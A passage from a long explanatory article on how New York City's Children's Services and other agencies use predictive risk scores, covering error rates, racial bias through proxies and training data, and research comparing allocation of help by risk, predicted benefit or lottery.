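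Most flags are still wrong because severe harm is rare. According to the audit, predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct." The agency reviews about 3,000 cases a year, so at least 1,500 reviews involve families in which it would not go on to confirm severe abuse.

The published audit figures don't include the model's precision or recall, but an early presentation allows a rough estimate of both. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes a version tested on about 200,000 children, of whom 5.7% had a confirmed allegation of severe harm within two years. In its example, a cutoff that flagged about 15% of the children caught half of those cases, with a false positive rate of 12%. At those rates, the model would correctly flag about 29 of every 1,000 children and wrongly flag about 113, so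 roughly one flag in five would be correct.

The agency's actual list is shorter, at about 6% of investigations, so a larger share of its flags are probably right. But a shorter list also misses more children. If the agency flagged 6 of every 100 children and half of the flags were right, the list would include 3 of the 5.7 who come to severe harm, or about half. Since most flags are wrong, the list probably includes fewer than that.

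### Race, neighborhood and confirmed abuse

Weiner and Chor list the child's race among about 200 predictors in the early version. The audited version left race out but, according to the audit, used "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)." These included the family's borough, community district and zoning area. Many New York neighborhoods are segregated, so scores can correlate with race even when the model doesn't use it, as in Chicago's lead model. Two children with identical histories could get different scores because they live in different districts.

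Geography might also help the model predict real danger to children. The agency could measure its effect by retraining the model without it, then comparing the accuracy and racial makeup of the two lists. It doesn't seem to have published such a test.

Removing geography from the model wouldn't fix bias in the outcome it predicts. According to the audit, the training data probably contained at least "some implicit and systemic biases," because the agency investigates some groups disproportionately. The Markup writes that Black families in the city are reported at seven times the rate of white families. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, says the agency is also more likely to conclude that there is evidence of abuse or neglect when the reported parent is Black. A model trained on confirmed abuse may therefore overstate the risk to Black children.

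Predicting only physical and sexual abuse probably reduces this problem. About 75% of the agency's cases in 2023 involved only allegations of neglect, according to Defector, and poverty is easier to mistake for neglect than for physical or sexual abuse. But staff still have to decide whether an injury was an accident, and they may judge similar injuries differently in different families.

The reviews can also distort the data used to retrain the model, by uncovering abuse that staff would otherwise have missed or by preventing abuse. The current training data include several years in which the model was already choosing cases for review, and the register lists no correction like the one Allegheny County made to its housing model.

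### The agency's replies

Kaufman acknowledged that "no predictive tool is entirely free from bias" but said the agency uses a mix of current and past data so that the model doesn't rely on historical patterns. Newer data help much less if the agency's practices still produce the same disparities, and Defector reports that 82% of the agency's investigations in 2024 involved Black or Latino families, who make up 48% of the city's population.

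The agency also checks whether the model performs about equally well for each racial group and whether it makes similar predictions for children with similar histories. Both checks are useful but rely on the agency's own records. A Black child and a white child may face the same danger but have different recorded histories because neighbors and teachers reported one family more often. If the model gave these children different scores, the second check would not detect the problem, because it only compares children with similar histories.

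How the agency defines equal performance also matters. Weiner and Chor set a goal of equal error rates across groups, but on the same slide they describe the technical test as similar AUC. Two groups with the same AUC can still have very different error rates. The state comptroller's 2023 audit credited the agency with taking steps to address possible bias, according to City & State (2023), but the public still can't see error rates by race.

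The agency hasn't studied whether reviews change what happens to children, including whether they are removed from home. Kaufman said that it isn't feasible to design an experiment to test this, that few cases end in removal, and that staff, not the model, make those decisions.

A modest experiment seems feasible, though. The agency could keep reviewing the highest-scoring cases and choose by lottery among those near the cutoff, where it already leaves out many similar families. Researchers in Colorado have used a lottery to test a child-welfare score. Even without a lottery, the agency could compare families just above the cutoff with those just below it. Investigators don't see the scores, which would make it easier to attribute any difference to the review. Hospital records of injuries would be a better measure than later confirmed reports, because a review might uncover more abuse even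 if no more had occurred.

### Five other models

Defector describes a suite of six surveillance algorithms at Children's Services. The register also lists six tools, but only five score children, and for different purposes.

| Tool | What it predicts | When | What the agency does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol | Confirmed physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Day 10 of an investigation | Reviews the highest-scoring cases |
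| Prevention Score Card | Another confirmed report within 24 months | Day 10 of services | Groups service providers by their families' average risk |
| Housing Prioritization | An application for shelter within 12 months | Day 14 of services | Considers the highest-scoring families for vouchers |
| Family Team Conference Model | A confirmed report within 24 months | About day 100 of services | Sends specialists to the highest-scoring families' planning meetings |
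| Service Utilization Model | A confirmed report within 24 months | Near the end of services | Looks for low-scoring families who have stayed a long time |
| Caseloads Projection | Open investigations in each borough over the next year | Every quarter | Assigns new staff |

"Services" here means prevention services, such as counseling and parenting classes, meant to keep children safe at home and out of foster care.

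The housing model is the clearest case of using a score to offer help. In the Columbia Data Science Institute's *When Every Number Is a Life*, Shruti Pandey, the agency's director of predictive analytics, describes it as a way to find the families most likely to become homeless and prioritize them for vouchers before a crisis. The register supports her basic claim. The city has set aside 100 vouchers for families in prevention services, and the model ranks those families by how likely they are to apply and qualify for shelter, though it is only one of several ways to find candidates. A service provider then meets with the family to assess its housing needs.

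The institute's article mentions housing instability among the risk factors the agency's tools analyze, but the register's entry for the housing model lists only child-welfare records, such as investigations and time in foster care. Nothing in the entry suggests that the model uses data on overdue rent or pending evictions. The outcome it predicts also leaves out families who lose their home but never apply for shelter. Without accuracy figures, it isn't clear whether the model identifies families at risk of homelessness any better than a caseworker who asks about the rent.

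Pandey also said in 2025 that the agency was considering using generative AI to analyze caseworkers' notes. The notes could add context that the current variables lack, but they contain caseworkers' opinions of parents, which would make bias harder to trace.

### When help and scrutiny share a record

The models used to prioritize families for housing vouchers and cases for review both use past investigations and time in foster care, so a family's history with Children's Services can raise its chance of either. Only parents already in the agency's prevention services can get one of these vouchers, so families who avoid the agency out of fear also lose access to them.

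Accepting services can also add to the data the agency holds on a family. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) found that the agency's model for predicting repeat maltreatment used at least 70 items from the assessments caseworkers complete while a family receives services. At least 21 more items counted enrollments in therapy programs. Washington doesn't report whether these items raise or lower a score, and the current register doesn't mention them. A parent deciding whether to accept counseling has no way to find out whether it would raise or lower the family's score.

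Some parents in the study said they had little real choice. A mother Washington calls Kaye said the agency offered her prevention services, court-supervised services, or the removal of her child, and she took the prevention services. Another mother, Kassy, reported an assault by her son's father to the police. An officer then reported her to the child abuse hotline, and caseworkers came to her home that night. Investigators didn't confirm maltreatment in either case. Kiara Harris, who also came to the agency's attention because of domestic violence, told Defector that she accepted services because she feared losing her daughter if she refused. She had hoped for diapers and other basics, but got frequent unannounced visits.

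These accounts show how officially voluntary services can feel compulsory. They can't show how many families avoid help, because all of these parents had already had contact with the agency. Only two of the 13 parents Washington interviewed knew about the algorithms, so the models can't have frightened most of them away. They feared the agency because it can take children. If the agency disclosed more about its scores, some parents might become even warier of its services, unless it also promised not to use records of voluntary help against them.

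Contact with the agency can have benefits too. In *Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026), several parents said that being flagged by the agency had moved them up the queue for public housing. Some families may therefore have to accept the agency's scrutiny to get a home sooner. Public housing is separate from the voucher program, so these accounts aren't evidence that the voucher model helped the parents.

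Gladys Carrión, who ran Children's Services until 2016, was asked that year about predictive analytics. She worried about "widening the net under the guise that we are going to help them," Abdurahman recounts.

### Erin Dalton moves to New York

In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Erin Dalton, the former head of Allegheny County's human services department, as commissioner of New York City's Department of Social Services. The department runs public benefits and the shelter system, with a budget of $18.5 billion and about 12,500 employees, according to Vital City's *Can Erin Dalton Make Progress in Curbing Chronic Homelessness?* The article, by a researcher who has worked with Dalton's former department, praises Dalton's record of linking data and inviting outside evaluations. Defector is much more critical and associates Dalton with a screening tool it considers unfair to poor and Black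 families.

Children's Services is a separate agency, so Dalton has no direct control over the severe-harm model. The Department of Social Services already uses the Homebase questionnaire and the model that ranks buildings by risk of tenant harassment. The city doesn't seem to have announced any new predictive tools for the department under Dalton.

Dalton's department in Pittsburgh held both child-welfare and homelessness records, but New York would need an agreement between two agencies to combine them. Shelter and benefits records might make the voucher model more accurate, but they would also give the agency that investigates parents more information about poor families, unless the agreement let the agency use the records only for housing.

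## Whether the people at highest risk benefit most from help

Most of the programs in Chicago, New York, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and the Bay Area give priority to people at high risk. This makes sense as a way to prevent crises only if people at higher risk also benefit more from help.

The **benefit** of a service is how much it lowers a person's chance of harm. Suppose a program has 100 places. In one group of tenants, help lowers the risk of homelessness from 60% to 55%, so giving this group all the places would prevent 5 cases of homelessness. In another group, help lowers the risk from 30% to 15%, so giving it all the places would prevent 15. A program that selected tenants by risk score would give all the places to the first group, even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

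Ranking by risk works well if help removes the same proportion of everyone's risk. If it removed a quarter, risk would fall by 15 points in the first group and 7.5 in the second. But a one-time payment may solve the whole problem for a tenant who missed a month's rent and do little for one who is also ill and has no income. Erin Dalton suspected that payments would do little for the tenants with the highest scores in Pittsburgh's rental-assistance pilot. When Dalton's former department added a homelessness model to its housing tool, it argued that the people most likely to stay homeless had the most to gain. Both views could be right, because a home may solve problems that a one-time payment can't.

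Benefit is much harder to check than risk. An agency can count how many people with a given score become homeless, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. Estimating benefit therefore requires a randomized trial or strong assumptions. Santa Clara County's trial of emergency payments can't show whether the highest scorers benefit most, because they were all eligible for money and so were left out of the lottery. In READI Chicago, the clearest gains were among men recommended by outreach workers, and these men had a lower average risk score than the men the model chose.

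### Assigning services by predicted benefit in St. Louis

*Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2023) estimates what a homeless services system could gain by matching each household to the service likely to help it most. The study used records of 13,940 households from a metropolitan area that a companion preprint by Kube (2023) identifies as St. Louis. The outcome was whether a household asked for homeless services again within two years of leaving them.

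About 14% of the households that got homelessness prevention came back, compared with 43% of those that went to emergency shelters. The two services took in different households, so this gap doesn't show that prevention works better. To adjust for those differences, the researchers trained a model on 35 facts about each household and the service it received. The model predicted each household's chance of returning under four services: prevention, emergency shelter, temporary help with rent, and transitional housing, which offers up to two years of shared accommodation with case management.

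For each of 166 weeks, a computer found the assignment with the fewest expected returns, using no more places in each service than the system had actually filled that week.

| 10,043 households | Number returning within two years |
|---|---|
| Original assignment, actual | 2,765 |
| Original assignment, predicted | 2,855 |
| Best assignment, predicted | 2,611 |
| Best assignment that raises no household's risk by more than 5 points, predicted | 2,644 |

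Kube and colleagues report a 5.57% reduction, comparing 2,611 predicted returns with 2,765 actual ones. Comparing two predictions instead gives a reduction of 244 households, or 8.5%. Either figure may be too high, because choosing the lowest predicted risk tends to select predictions that are too low by chance. The results also depend heavily on the data. An earlier version of the study, *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* by Kube, Das and Fowler, covered fewer households and predicted that returns would fall from 43.7% to 31.9%.

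The best assignment would lower the chance of returning for 35% of households and raise it for 21%. The rest would stay in the same service. Many of the gains come from swaps in which some households benefit more than others are harmed. The risk would fall by an average of 12 percentage points for households moved from shelter to prevention, and rise by an average of only 3 for those moved the other way.

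In this study, assigning services by benefit mostly favored households in greater need. Of those already homeless when they entered the system, 80% would do better and 10% would do worse. Of those about to lose their housing, 5% would do better and 36% would do worse. The households that would do worse had higher incomes, averaging $2,009 a month compared with $872 for those that would do better, but they had more children.

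The measure of success makes some of these trades look better than they are. If a family that could have kept its home with prevention aid goes to a shelter instead, the calculation includes only the extra chance that the family will ask for help again, not the harm of the shelter stay itself.

The estimates also assume that the 35 facts cover everything important that affected which service each household received. If caseworkers tended to give prevention to families who seemed likely to cope, the estimates would overstate how much prevention helped.

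*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), a study of housing in Los Angeles, likewise questions whether giving the most vulnerable people the most intensive housing produces the best overall results. One version of the paper estimates that assigning housing based on predicted outcomes would raise the rate at which people leave homelessness by 5.16%.

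### The Camden trial and regression to the mean

A program that selects people in crisis can appear to work even if it has no effect. The Camden Coalition, a nonprofit in Camden, New Jersey, used daily hospital data to find patients with frequent hospital stays. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them at home, took them to medical appointments and helped them apply for benefits. This approach, known as hotspotting, attracted national attention, and federal funding helped spread it to other cities. Much of the early evidence came from comparing 36 patients' health spending before and after the program.

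A randomized trial of 800 patients, published in 2020, found no effect on readmissions. Within 180 days of leaving the hospital, 62.3% of patients in the program were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from about 6 percentage points lower in the program group to 8 points higher.

The share of the program's patients with a hospital stay fell from 100% in the six months before they enrolled to about 62% in the six months after, but the control group's rate fell by a similar amount. Without the control group, the program would have looked like a great success. The earlier rate was 100% because patients qualified only if they had had another hospital stay in the previous six months, so the rate was almost certain to fall.

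This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected at an extreme moment to move back toward their usual level. A different starting point would have made the program look harmful. Only about a third of its patients had a hospital stay between 12 and 18 months before they enrolled, and the rate after they enrolled was 29 points higher.

The same thing can happen when a city selects people soon after an eviction filing or a mental health crisis, because some of them would have recovered anyway.

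The trial doesn't show that patients at very high risk are beyond help. Similar programs for Medicare patients had reduced readmissions by 15% to 45% in other randomized trials. Camden's patients had used hospitals nearly twice as much as the patients in most of those programs, so people at somewhat lower risk may benefit more from this kind of help. But Camden's patients were also younger and had more complicated social problems, which could explain the difference in results.

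The Camden program may have achieved some of its other goals. J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States* lists a later paper whose title reports better care coordination. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), a reanalysis written partly by Coalition staff, found fewer readmissions in the first 90 days among patients who took part more. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because patients who can keep appointments may be more likely to stay out of the hospital anyway.

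### Better predictions or more help

Money spent on prediction can't also be spent on help. In *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) used a mathematical model to compare two ways of choosing whom to help. An agency can pay to predict each person's welfare and then help those who are worst off, or it can use free statistics to choose the worst-off neighborhoods or schools, where staff pass over some of the people who are doing best.

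Suppose an agency can afford 100 payments, and a perfect prediction model costs as much as 20 of them. With the model, the agency makes 80 payments, all to people in need. Without it, the agency makes 100 payments in the poorest neighborhoods. If 90% of those recipients are in need, it reaches 90 people in need, which is more than it would with the model. If only 60% are, it reaches 60, and buying the model would have been better.

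Neighborhood targeting therefore works well when poverty is concentrated, or when the budget is so small that the agency can reach only the poorest places. Shirali and colleagues compared the two approaches using family incomes in selected school districts, with prediction costing 20% of the budget. Choosing districts worked better in the Los Angeles area and New York, while choosing individual students worked better in Utah, where the districts were more equal.

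The basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from help, except people already doing so well that they have little room to improve. A more general version assumes that people benefit less the better off they are. Both therefore assume that the worst off gain at least as much as anyone else, so neither can be used to test whether they do.

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) replied in *Who Pays the RENT?* that the result may not hold for door-to-door outreach, where workers can't easily tell which tenants need help. In eviction data from St. Louis City and County, an area known for racial and economic segregation, they found high-risk buildings spread across many neighborhoods. With a budget large enough to visit every building in three St. Louis County neighborhoods, workers would prevent an estimated 67 evictions by visiting only high-risk buildings, compared with 12 by visiting every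 building in those three neighborhoods.

These figures come from a simulation in which a visit cuts any building's eviction risk by 30%, so buildings at higher risk automatically benefit more. Mashiat and colleagues count the cost of travel but not of making the predictions.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) asked whether an agency should improve its model or screen more people. They measure success by recall, the share of the worst-off people whom the agency identifies. They compare the gain in recall from screening one more percent of the population with the gain from explaining one more percent of the variation in people's outcomes. If the extra screening produces twice the gain, the agency should be willing to pay up to twice as much for it as for the improvement to the model.

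"The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off" finds that improving a model helps most when it explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most real systems fall in between, where screening more people usually finds more of those at risk than improving the model does. The paper tests this on records of about 275,000 German jobseekers, using a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of those who would be out of work for more than a year, and screening 25% found 56%. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model.

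Using a model can still cost less than using a simple rule. In Pittsburgh's rental-assistance tests, the best models found 20 future homelessness cases per 100 people, while a simple rule based on past homelessness found 15. To find 5 more cases with the simple rule, the county would have to make at least 33 more payments a month, assuming that people further down the list are at no greater risk. Those payments would cost $33,000 to $165,000 a month, at $1,000 to $5,000 each, which could easily exceed the cost of running a model. But they would also help 33 more households.

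Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measure how many people an agency finds, not how much its help improves their lives. They also assume that a false alarm does no harm, which isn't true of child-welfare investigations.

*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that when inequality is high or the budget is large, an agency can do more good by acting earlier on rougher predictions than by waiting for more accurate ones.

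More recent work suggests that ranking groups by benefit may take less data than researchers had thought. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, point out that an agency doesn't need a precise estimate for a group whose benefit is far above or below the cutoff. Groups near the cutoff have similar benefits, so mixing them up reduces the total benefit only slightly. Their method needs roughly a tenth as much data as the standard one to get within 10% of the best possible total benefit, ignoring constant factors. In tests on data from five randomized trials, including some in education and health care, it came close to the best possible choice with few samples.

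The method relies on benefits being reasonably spread out across groups. It also needs more data when the benefits are small, as they were in Santa Clara County's trial.

### Need, benefit or a lottery

Even with perfect estimates of benefit, an agency would still have to decide whom to serve. Suppose the two groups in the first example have 100 people each, and the program has 100 places for them.

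| Who gets the places | Crises averted | Crises left in the higher-risk group | Crises left in the lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at highest risk | 5 | 55 | 30 |
| People who benefit most | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| Winners of a lottery (average result) | 10 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

Ranking people by benefit averts the most crises but widens the gap between the groups from 30 to 45, whereas ranking by risk narrows it from 30 to 25. On these numbers, serving the higher-risk group first does more good only if averting a crisis for one of its members is worth more than three times as much as averting one in the other group.

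Giving priority to the people at highest risk might be right even if help improves their measured outcomes less. Many people believe that helping someone matters more the worse off they are, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. The same recorded event can also harm some people much more than others. Losing an apartment may mean a few weeks on a relative's couch for one person and sleeping outside with a serious illness for another. Some benefits also never appear in the measured outcome, such as a year in a safe room for someone who later returns to a shelter.

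Ranking people by benefit can also put them at a disadvantage because of a program's own failings. If a program has no Spanish-speaking caseworkers, its Spanish-speaking clients may benefit less, and a model trained on its results would rank them lower. It would be better to hire caseworkers who speak Spanish.

The case for ranking by benefit is that the people spared the ten extra crises may also be poor and frightened. Putting the highest-risk group first does its members little good if the help barely changes their chances. A high risk score also doesn't always identify the people who are worst off now. Someone likely to lose an apartment next year may be in less distress today than someone who has already lost one.

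Neither rule guarantees equal results for different racial groups. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) proves that ranking people by vulnerability will usually lead to unequal outcomes, even with a perfectly calibrated score. If two groups have the same risk and get the same help, but the help works better for one, the other will have more crises. Giving that group more help could even out the results, but then people with the same risk would have different chances of getting help.

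The choice of rule for deciding whom to help depends on a program's goal, so the public should be able to see and debate that choice. In *Data-Driven Decision-Making*, Kube (2022) stresses the importance of explicitly matching decision tools to an agency's goals. A city whose stated goal is to prevent as much homelessness as possible may undermine it by ranking people by risk.

A lottery makes the most sense when people have similar claims. Few models can reliably tell someone with a 31% risk from someone with a 30% risk, yet a strict ranking may house only the first. A lottery gives them the same chance, and applicants can't improve their odds by being more persuasive or better at filling in forms. But people left out of the pool still get nothing, and a lottery open to everyone would give many places to people who would have been fine without help.

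An agency can avoid much of that waste by serving the clearest cases first and holding a lottery among the rest, as Santa Clara County did. It could also give more tickets to people in greater need. A lottery also lets the agency find out who benefits most, by comparing winners with losers at each level of risk. The agency would learn most by including some of the people with the highest risk scores, but it would then have to turn away some of those it believes are in the greatest danger.
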